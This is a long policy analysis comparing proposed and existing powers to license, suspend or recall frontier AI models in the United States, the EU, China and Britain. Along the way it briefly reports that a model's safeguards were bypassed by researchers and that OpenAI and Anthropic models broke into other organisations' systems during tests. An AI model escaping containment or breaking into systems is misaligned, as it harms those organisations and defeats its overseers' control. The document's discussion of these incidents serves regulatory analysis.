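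In other respects the bill is narrow, and it might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only to systems that the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act also covers development and internal use, so it could have applied to the breach if the danger had been large enough.

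The revenue test could create another gap. Broadband Breakfast describes it as $500 million earned from the system in the previous year, which would exclude a newly released model, however capable it was. Politico describes it as $500 million a year from "such technology", which would cover any new model from an established company. The sponsors presumably want new models from these companies to be covered.

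Neither bill was close to becoming law in December 2026. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, hoped to pass it before the Congress ended in early January. The FRONTIER Act was still changing. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision but did not publish its text.

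As introduced, the bill would stop states from requiring a developer to obtain approval for a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Her revision would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal rules do, so a state licensing requirement might survive.

The House had been slow with AI legislation in general. Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, but Lieu will be part of the House leadership from January, so at least one of these ideas is likely to come back.

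### The June order under section 8

Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been law on 12 June 2026, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had used section 8 against Anthropic instead of export controls. These would have been the latest possible dates:

| Date | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The provisional order takes effect |
| 15 June | Four congressional committees must have a copy |
| 22 June | Last day for Anthropic to ask for a hearing |
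| 22 July | Last day for a decision, if Anthropic asked on 22 June |
| 27 July | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 24 October | A final order issued on 26 July lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

The actual controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so these deadlines would not have brought it back any sooner. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 13 June, Lutnick could have taken until 13 July to decide, almost two weeks after the model came back online. Anthropic's engineers and its co-founder got a quicker result by negotiating, so the deadlines would be more useful to a company that could not get a meeting.

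Anthropic would still have gained a good deal. On the first night it would have received a written description of the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any possible fix. At the hearing it could have seen everything the government had relied on, including Amazon's findings. If Lutnick had decided that the hours of talks on Friday were not enough notice but that he could not wait, he would have had to explain that in writing. He could also have ordered Anthropic to block the bypass, or suspended Fable 5 until it had a filter that did so, without needing a rule about foreigners.

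Section 8 would have weakened the government's bargaining position as well. Lutnick would have had to lift the order once the danger had passed, whether or not Anthropic had promised staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic might still have offered them to win goodwill, but Lutnick could not lawfully have kept the model offline to get them.

No judge could have reviewed a suspension order against Anthropic, because provisional orders cannot be reviewed and Lutnick withdrew the controls before a final order would have been due. Section 8 offers a hearing only to the developer, so customers such as Legion Legaltech would have had no part in it.

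To justify the order, Lutnick would have needed a preliminary view that Fable 5 created a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The code that Amazon's researchers obtained seems to fall well short of that, so he would have had to argue that one gap in the safeguards made others likely. Anthropic would have replied that other public models could write the same code, so the help was already "publicly available". But a separate clause excludes public information from the definition only if people can get it from somewhere "other than a foundation model", which would rule out those models as a source. The two clauses support opposite conclusions, and a hearing officer could have found for either side.

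If Lutnick had still preferred export controls, Anthropic could have sued immediately, arguing that section 8 was the only lawful route. The government would have replied that his letter was about foreign military intelligence. Anthropic could then have used David Sacks's public statements about a cyber weapon as evidence against that claim. Strangely, the company would have reached a judge faster by challenging export controls, even though they were the wrong law to use, than by challenging an order made under section 8.

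### Who pays for delay, and who has to prove what

Licensing makes developers and users wait for safe models, while relying on suspension orders leaves the public exposed to a dangerous model until officials stop it. Suppose companies release 20 frontier models a year, one of which is dangerous. A 60-day review delays the other 19 by a total of 1,140 days. Suppose also that, without a review, officials need ten days to find the dangerous model and stop it. The review then prevents more harm than it causes only if a day of that model's availability does more than 114 times as much harm as a day without a safe one.

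The figure of 114 is a high bar for a hosted model that might help someone break into a company's network, but a trivial one for a hosted model that might help someone start a pandemic. The calculation also assumes that the review catches the dangerous model and that a later order works. If the developer publishes the weights, the harm would not stop on the tenth day, so the case for requiring permission first becomes much stronger.

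The burden of proof probably matters even more than the delay. If Carpenter and Ezell are right that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, whoever bears that burden will often fail to meet it. A strict licence puts it on the developer, so officials can keep a harmless model off the market because its maker cannot rule out a catastrophe. Section 8 puts it on the government, which may be unable to show adequate evidence of a danger that is real but has never occurred. The same problem arises elsewhere in the FRONTIER Act, where inspectors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking account of how probable each is.

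Licences tend to favour established companies. OpenAI can pay a department to prepare applications and earn revenue from its existing products while it waits, whereas a new company may have nothing to sell until the licence arrives. This is a reason for some caution about Amodei's proposal, although the power he asked for would apply to his own company first.

Stopping powers also favour large companies, though less obviously. Anthropic had older models to offer its customers during the June shutdown, while a startup with a single product might not survive 45 days without it. The FRONTIER Act adds to this imbalance because its rule against using other laws protects only developers who have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold. Officials could still send an export-control letter to a smaller company, which would get no hearing and almost no review. The Under Secretary can raise the threshold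 but not lower it, so the protected group could shrink.

A licence does offer one protection against favouritism, which was among Amodei's concerns. Every covered model gets a decision, so a rejected company can compare its treatment with a rival's. A power to stop a model creates a record only when officials use it. Critics of the June order complained that the government had not acted against GPT-5.5, and under section 8 the Secretary would not have had to explain that choice.

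For hosted models, section 8 is the better design, provided Congress lets a judge review provisional orders and adopts Lieu and Moran's shutdown duty. Officials must produce evidence for a suspension and can reverse a mistaken one within hours. Publishing the weights of a very capable model is different enough to justify its own licence. The FRONTIER Act already treats a release of weights as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so Congress could require approval at that point without delaying the launch of models that can still be switched off.

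## How the European Union and China control entry to their markets

The European Union and China already have working systems, while American lawmakers are still choosing between licences before release and powers to stop a model afterwards. A developer can release a frontier model in Europe without permission, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can then act to remove it. In China, officials must approve a chatbot before the public can use it. Both systems cover foreign companies, whatever their own governments think of the model.

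### Release without a licence in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies directly in all 27 member states. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to developers of the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. They must also assess and reduce its "systemic risks", which broadly means large-scale harm to safety, health or fundamental rights. They do not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. Before releasing a model in the EU, a developer from outside it must appoint a representative there for the Commission to deal with.

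These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 and depended on companies' goodwill until then. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Claude Mythos model and had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers took effect.

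Six days before that date, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* dates to 27 July. The package postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the package gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, sole supervision of products that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT. The Commission's current edition of the Act shows no changes to the articles on removing a model or fining its developer.

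### From a question to a recall

The AI Office prefers to start with an informal conversation. If that is not enough, the Commission can send a formal request for information. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a developer that does not reply can expect another request before any fine.

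The AI Office can also test the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. *Article 92* in the European Commission's edition allows this if the developer's information is not enough to judge whether it is complying, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the AI Office demand access to the weights, the servers that host the model and anything else the developer's own staff can reach. The AI Office can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the testers are trying. In the United States, by contrast, developers show officials unreleased models voluntarily.

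Finally, the Commission can ask for changes. *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition lets it request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the developer's ordinary duties under the Act;
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

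Withdrawing a product stops further supply, while recalling it also covers products customers already have. The two have nearly the same effect for a hosted model, but a full recall of published weights is impossible.

The AI Act words the power to remove a model from the market more loosely than the power to demand safety fixes, which requires an evaluation and a serious concern. Removal need only be necessary and appropriate. Taken literally, that is nearly as broad as the public-interest ground for cancelling a British passport. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because the Act's preamble describes removal as a way to enforce the developer's obligations, and EU law requires officials to act proportionately. But the European Parliament and the member states could have written that limit into the article.

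The word "request" is also misleading, because a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores an Article 93 request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition. The €15 million limit is the higher one only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, may be too low to force a large company to comply. For a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the fine would equal 15% of its European revenue for the year, or about 55 days of European sales. If the Commission ordered the model withdrawn for six months, the developer would lose less money by keeping it online and paying one fine. However, the Commission could presumably fine it again, and few companies would want an open fight with a regulator.

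If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also settle the matter by making them binding. Anthropic's talks with the Commerce Department in June ended in a similar way, but under Article 93 the commitments must address the risk, which leaves officials less room to ask for something else they want.

### The developer's rights

AI developers get their basic protections from a single sentence, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024). It gives them the same procedural rights that Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gives companies that sell ordinary products such as toys or machinery.

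An authority must state the "exact grounds" for any measure and tell the company without delay what remedies are available and the deadline for using them. Before acting, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

Suppose these rules had applied to Claude Fable 5, and the Commission had told Anthropic on Friday 12 June that it wanted the model withdrawn. Unless the case was urgent, the Commission could not have acted before 26 June. In an urgent case it could have acted that evening, but it would have had to give Anthropic the exact grounds without delay and a hearing soon afterwards.

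The Implementing Regulation adds an emergency power that came into force on 10 August. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market before release, but only in a particular case. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence on its face shows a breach of the Act. It cannot use the power against a dangerous model whose developer appears to have followed all the rules. The Regulation sets no date on which an interim order lapses.

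This power may be open to challenge. The Commission based the Regulation on two provisions of the Act, one on arrangements for evaluations and the other on procedure and safeguards for fining developers. Neither mentions keeping a model off the market in an emergency. A developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a power only the EU's legislators could grant, which was Coke's objection to King James's proclamations. The Commission would answer that it could already restrict a model under Article 93 and had only added a faster procedure. That is a reasonable reply, but interim measures go further than Article 93 because they are orders rather than requests.

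A developer facing a fine gets the fullest protection. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. The developer can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see nearly the whole file unredacted, except for officials' internal papers, but may not reveal the contents to the developer. This resembles the British system of special advocates, who see secret evidence in passport cases, except that the developer picks its own lawyers and experts.

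These rules on access to the file apply only when the Commission is considering a fine. A developer that has to withdraw a model but faces no fine gets only the exact grounds and a hearing, even though the withdrawal might cost it more than a fine would. It could still rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right of access to their own file.

The EU's courts can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to the part of its preamble printed in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase fines. Judges can annul other decisions but generally cannot replace them with their own. A withdrawal stays in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspends it. The courts could very probably review an Article 93 request even if the Commission argued that it was not a decision, because they look at whether a measure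 has binding legal effects, not at its name, and disobeying a request can lead to a fine.

Customers have few rights in this process. A company that builds on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the developer, and if its complaint started the case, the Commission must hear the company before closing the case. A customer who wants the model to stay online has no equivalent right.

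### Four months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Euractiv's account suggests most of the requests were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security. The Commission asked these developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

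By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission demanded more information from both companies (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

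By 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings might open that month or in January. The Commission had not publicly used its power to remove a model.

It may also lack the power to punish these incidents, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the companies might have failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. Because the Act is built around what companies put on the market,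 officials have a clear role when a model goes on sale, but it is doubtful whether they have one before then, even if the model has already done damage in Europe.

The Commission's caution is partly due to staffing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor developers from OpenAI to China's DeepSeek. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge EU leaders to make sure the Act is fully enforced, with information requests followed by evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used, and want the EU to be able to check these declarations. That request seems more urgent, because the Commission cannot state exact grounds for a withdrawal if it only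 knows what the developer has told it.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government agencies issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover models that a company builds for research or for its own staff. A provider must complete a security assessment and a filing if its public service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", in the translation used by Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Officials apply that phrase broadly enough to cover most chatbots.

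In China, a provider applies to file a generative AI service through its local cyberspace office, and the national Cyberspace Administration of China completes the filing. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs just a local registration. The administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or features by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

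The agency has accepted so many services that filing is clearly not a rare favour. But it announces only the services it has accepted, so nobody outside can work out the refusal rate.

A filing covers a particular service and how people use it. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence features to iPads and laptops, according to a headline linked from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). This also shows that a foreign company can complete a filing. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so they have not needed to file.

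### What Chinese officials test

In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets out what the assessment covers. It lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

Some of the tests have exact pass marks. The provider must put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Reviewers must check at least 4,000 items from the training data by hand, and 98% of them must pass. The provider can do this work itself or hire an assessor. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials then question the model themselves.

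The limit on refusing harmless questions is a good idea, because otherwise a provider could pass by making its model refuse almost everything. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5's new filter would block some harmless questions.

These pass marks work better for judging ordinary conversation than for preventing rare disasters. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which is tolerable if those answers are rude but not if they explain how to make a virus. The pass marks also do not measure how well a model can break into computers. Fable 5 might have passed easily, yet American officials wanted it offline because of one bypass.

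### A licence in all but name

Chinese law calls this process a filing, not a licence. China's general rules on algorithms let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts, and officials may reject only an incomplete file. In practice, however, officials clear generative AI services before they open to the public. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie chatbot to everyone on 31 August 2023, after officials had cleared the first group of services. Digital Policy Alert puts the system under "Authorisation, registration and licensing" and describes the instrument as a registration requirement, which fits both the practice and the legal wording.

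Whether China's approval is called a filing or a licence affects what developers can demand. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, ministries cannot create a licence through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are rules of that kind. The same law requires an official who refuses a licence to give written reasons and explain how to appeal, and an authority that withdraws a valid licence in the public interest to compensate the holder for any loss of property. By calling its approval a filing, the government avoids the question of whether it had the power to require a licence, and developers may lose these protections.

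A provider that skips the filing risks a warning, an order to correct the violation and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspension of the service. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have it blocked. Every app already online must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, which makes unfiled ones easier to spot. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly digest, reports that officials dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a national campaign against abuses of AI. That total does not separate failures to file from other violations.

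The Interim Measures provide no appeal against a refused filing. A company could use China's general procedures, which allow 60 days to ask for an official reconsideration and usually six months to sue. If the national agency made the decision, the same agency would reconsider it. To sue, the company would have to persuade a court that it can review a refused filing. The agency is also the office of a Communist Party commission, which makes it awkward to sue because Chinese courts do not review the Party's decisions. There appears to be no published ruling on a refused AI filing.

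In July 2026, China's economic planning agency was promising to speed up an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. A national law could create a genuine licence, with the written reasons and compensation that go with it, but in early December it was not clear whether this one would.

### Who bears the doubt

The two systems begin from opposite assumptions about a model nobody has examined yet.

| | European Union | China |
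|---|---|---|
| Before release | Notify the Commission, if the model is among the most advanced | Pass an assessment and complete a filing, for most public services |
| Who decides | The Commission, for all member states | Local cyberspace offices, then the national one |
| Main concern | Systemic risk and breaches of the Act | Mostly the content of answers and training data |
| Hearing | Ten working days beforehand, or as soon as possible afterwards if urgent | None provided for a refused filing |
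| Court review | EU courts | General administrative law, apparently untested |
| Use by late 2026 | Requests for information | 1,245 services filed |

When the evidence is unclear, a model stays online in Europe, because the Commission has to find grounds for removing it, write them down and defend them. The same model stays offline in China, where an official can leave the filing incomplete and the company then has to work out what to change.

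Unlike Europe's approach, China's lets officials examine every covered service before the public uses it. In Europe, the Commission might learn about a dangerous ability only after millions of people have access to it. But China uses its early checks mainly to control what chatbots say, and checking for political content does little to prevent a cyberattack. Another government could check models before release, as China does, but test them for dangerous abilities instead. It could also follow the European procedure of giving reasons for its decisions, whether it checks models before or after release.

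### Passports and visas

The European Commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China control market entry more as a country controls visas than as a Home Secretary controls passports. A traveller's own state issues the passport, and other states accept it as evidence of identity, but it does not oblige them to let the traveller in. They can also require a visa, which is their own permission to enter.

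Market control works like a visa. The European Commission decides whether a Californian model may stay on the EU market, the Chinese government decides whether it may enter China's, and neither decision binds the other. China requires approval before a model enters its market. The EU lets models enter without prior approval, but it requires some of them to be reported to the authorities and can order a model off the market. The Commission's decisions apply in every member state, much as a short-stay Schengen visa from one European country is normally valid in the others.

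If the Commission withdrew a hosted model, the developer could block European users and keep serving everyone else, much as a traveller who loses a visa can still visit other countries. Losing a passport rules out nearly all foreign travel. Lutnick's order had worldwide effect because Anthropic is an American company, and in that respect the United States acted like the state that issues a passport. But a passport's main purpose is to be shown to other countries to gain entry, and models have no equivalent document, because European and Chinese officials do not ask for an American certificate before admitting one.

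Someone refused a visa also tends to have fewer rights than someone refused a passport, because states owe less to foreigners who want to enter than to their own citizens. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors challenged the government's refusal to admit Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist they had invited to speak, arguing that they had a right to hear him. The US Supreme Court accepted that the First Amendment was involved, but held that the government needed only a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" to exclude him, and that judges would not investigate further once it gave one. People who want to use a foreign AI model are in much the same position as those professors, and an American court might treat their claim the same way.

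A state can choose to treat foreigners more generously. In *Koushkaki* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that member states may refuse a short-stay visa only on the grounds listed in EU law, although officials have wide discretion in judging whether a ground applies. EU law also entitles applicants who are refused to reasons and an appeal. Article 94 of the AI Act similarly gives a company from San Francisco the same rights as one from Paris. If the EU tried to take an Anthropic model offline, the company would be entitled to exact grounds, a hearing and full court review, almost none of which it was entitled to under the export controls the US government used in June.

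## Britain's lack of power over models built abroad

The British government cannot order a frontier model off the market, as the European Commission can. A developer in San Francisco can offer a new model to British users without the government's permission, and no minister can block it on the ground that it is dangerous. When the United States forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, British users lost access too, and their government could neither review nor lift the order.

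### Ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the business department, opened an inquiry into AI security risks in October. MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put that evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

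Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November and lists ten gaps in British law. Five of them concern what the government can find out. Developers do not have to give officials access to a model, let outsiders verify their safety claims, produce safety evidence before release or report incidents, and whistleblowers have too little protection. The other five are:

- no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable;
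- too few controls on training, containment and a company's own use of a model before release;
- no power to restrict or halt deployment;
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
- inadequate liability and redress.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models. But AISI is not a regulator, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI found that a new model could help someone attack a hospital and the developer disagreed, ministers could ask for a delay, but the developer could release the model anyway.

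A power to halt deployment would be little use without some of the other items on the list. A minister who could not demand access or incident reports would have to rely on what the developer chose to disclose, or on a tip from a competitor. Until someone defines acceptable risk, developers cannot know what would get a model stopped, which was one of Anthropic's complaints in June.

The committee suggests that Britain may need five things together, rather than a single licensing law: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Under a duty to prevent harm, developers would be free to release models but would be punished if they were careless. The committee also wants "Government, accountable to Parliament" to decide what risk is acceptable, which would give ministers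 a role somewhat like the Home Secretary's over passports, but under an Act.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and said Britain has many regulators but no single body to coordinate them. If Parliament wanted a British authority to issue and revoke permissions for models, it would have to create or choose one.

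### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Some MPs and peers have tried to fill the gaps by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to update regulations that protect the computer systems behind energy, health, transport and drinking water. In a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the minister introducing the bill explained the regulations' precise scope by saying "We regulate only where we must".

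The Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent.

The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could therefore have used the power only after an attack or failure had begun. A test showing that a model could bring down a hospital network would not have been enough, and neither would the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5.

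Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order and rehearse using it, much as the AI Kill Switch Act would require of American developers. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days. But the amendment protected the company's rights poorly. Only if officials enforced the rules because they suspected an offence would the company have been entitled to written reasons and able to apply to the High Court, which could order compensation. A company that obeyed a shutdown order would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review. The order also had no expiry date.

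On 16 June, four days after Fable 5 went offline, MPs debated the amendment and a clause that would have made the government publish a strategy for reducing the risks of relying on foreign technology. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) prints the clause, and Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs rejected it by 255 votes to 77. Britain had just seen a vivid example of the risk, but the clause would also have committed the government to favouring British suppliers, which MPs could reasonably oppose.

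The bill went to the Lords the next day, where peers asked whether it covered AI models at all. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones to add "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill regulates. They said it was meant to find out whether the existing definition already included large language models. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that in September peers were also calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

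Ministers then moved some way towards them. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could better address AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, gave near-miss reporting as an example. A week later the government tabled a new clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is intended to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow.

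Critics thought the clause went much further. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Elle Smith (2026) says it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests, with sanctions for refusing. She also objects that ministers introduced it so late that peers had only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October.

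The two descriptions are compatible, because a clause meant for investigating incidents can still be worded broadly. Much depends on the detailed rules, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend, so MPs and peers would be approving the power before they knew how ministers meant to use it. They would still have more say than in 2013, when Theresa May rewrote the passport policy without a vote.

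As Smith explains it, the clause would apply to foreign developers through their British customers. If an energy company relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier" and fall under the bill. That gives Britain a sensible legal connection to a company in California, but the bill might not cover a model that people used only at home. In August, Lord Ravensdale had wanted to narrow the bill so that supplying a single essential service would not be enough to bring a company under it.

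A month after the government tabled the new clause, the Commons committee still listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment as one of ten gaps. The bill was also not yet law. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December.

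### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a national law on frontier AI on 6 December. He said that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and said that no country could pass such a law alone. Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

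The British public has access to released models and AISI has access to unreleased ones, and Britain could lose one kind of access without the other. Developers sell released models to British customers, so they would lose money by leaving the market. They earn no revenue from letting AISI test unreleased models, so they would lose much less by ending that arrangement. Reynolds's argument is therefore stronger for AISI's access than for the public's.

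A developer willing to work with AISI may also need the US government's agreement. The United States blocked British officials from testing new models before release, then reversed this in October 2026. Narayan told Parliament that month that ministers had been working with developers and the US government for weeks to "retain access", and that AISI was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

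This episode supports Reynolds's view of how dependent Britain is but undermines his remedy. Britain had no frontier AI law when its officials were shut out, or when its citizens lost access to Fable 5. Not legislating may please American companies and officials, but it did not guarantee access either time.

A British law requiring developers to let AISI test models would not have solved the problem either. The June order against Anthropic barred all foreigners, including AISI's staff, from access. To obey both the British law and the American order, Anthropic would have had to keep the model out of Britain, which is what Reynolds fears.

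Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith, who cites the research, blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial priorities. If EU regulation explained all of the difference between Britain and the EU, it would affect four more releases in every hundred.

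That figure should only partly reassure Britain. The EU has more than six times as many people, so companies have more reason to accept its rules. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, so the research may be a poor guide to a regime that actually removes models. The average also hides the cases that matter most. If criminals attacked a bank with the newest model and the bank could not use it, access to 93 of the last 100 models would be little help.

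Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, answers Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Legally, he is clearly right, and Britain already sets terms for foreign websites. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to those with large numbers of British users and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Britain would also have companies within its borders to regulate. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there.

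Whether companies would stay depends on what the law required of them. Requiring a licence before release would delay each new model's arrival in Britain, and a developer might choose to delay it further. A power to suspend a model in an emergency would not burden a developer until a minister used it. Reynolds's objection is a good reason for a medium-sized country that builds few frontier models to avoid requiring licences. It is a weak argument against an emergency power, provided the law defines an emergency tightly and gives the developer a quick hearing.

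AISI's position is harder to protect, because developers may be less open with testers whose findings could lead to a suspension. Parliament could give the suspension power to another body and let AISI keep testing by agreement, but AISI would have to be free to warn that body about a serious danger, and developers would know this. Some loss of openness seems unavoidable, and it has to be weighed against the present arrangement, in which AISI can discover a danger but nobody can act on it.

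### Who would issue a passport for a model?

A passport works abroad because several institutions have agreed on what it means. The holder's state checks their identity and issues the document. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets a common format, so that a machine in Tokyo can read a passport from Peru. The chip in a modern passport carries the issuing state's digital signature, and a border officer's computer can check that the signature is genuine and the data unaltered. States can also report lost, stolen and revoked passports to an Interpol database that officers in other countries search.

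Revocation depends on the same system. If the Home Secretary cancels a passport and reports the cancellation, an officer abroad can find out about it even though the booklet still looks valid. The officer does not need to know the reason for the decision or agree with it.

AI models have none of this. Parliament cannot change that by calling a British permission a passport, because no other country has promised to ask for one. The EU's and China's powers to control their own markets are more like visas, as a British licence would be.

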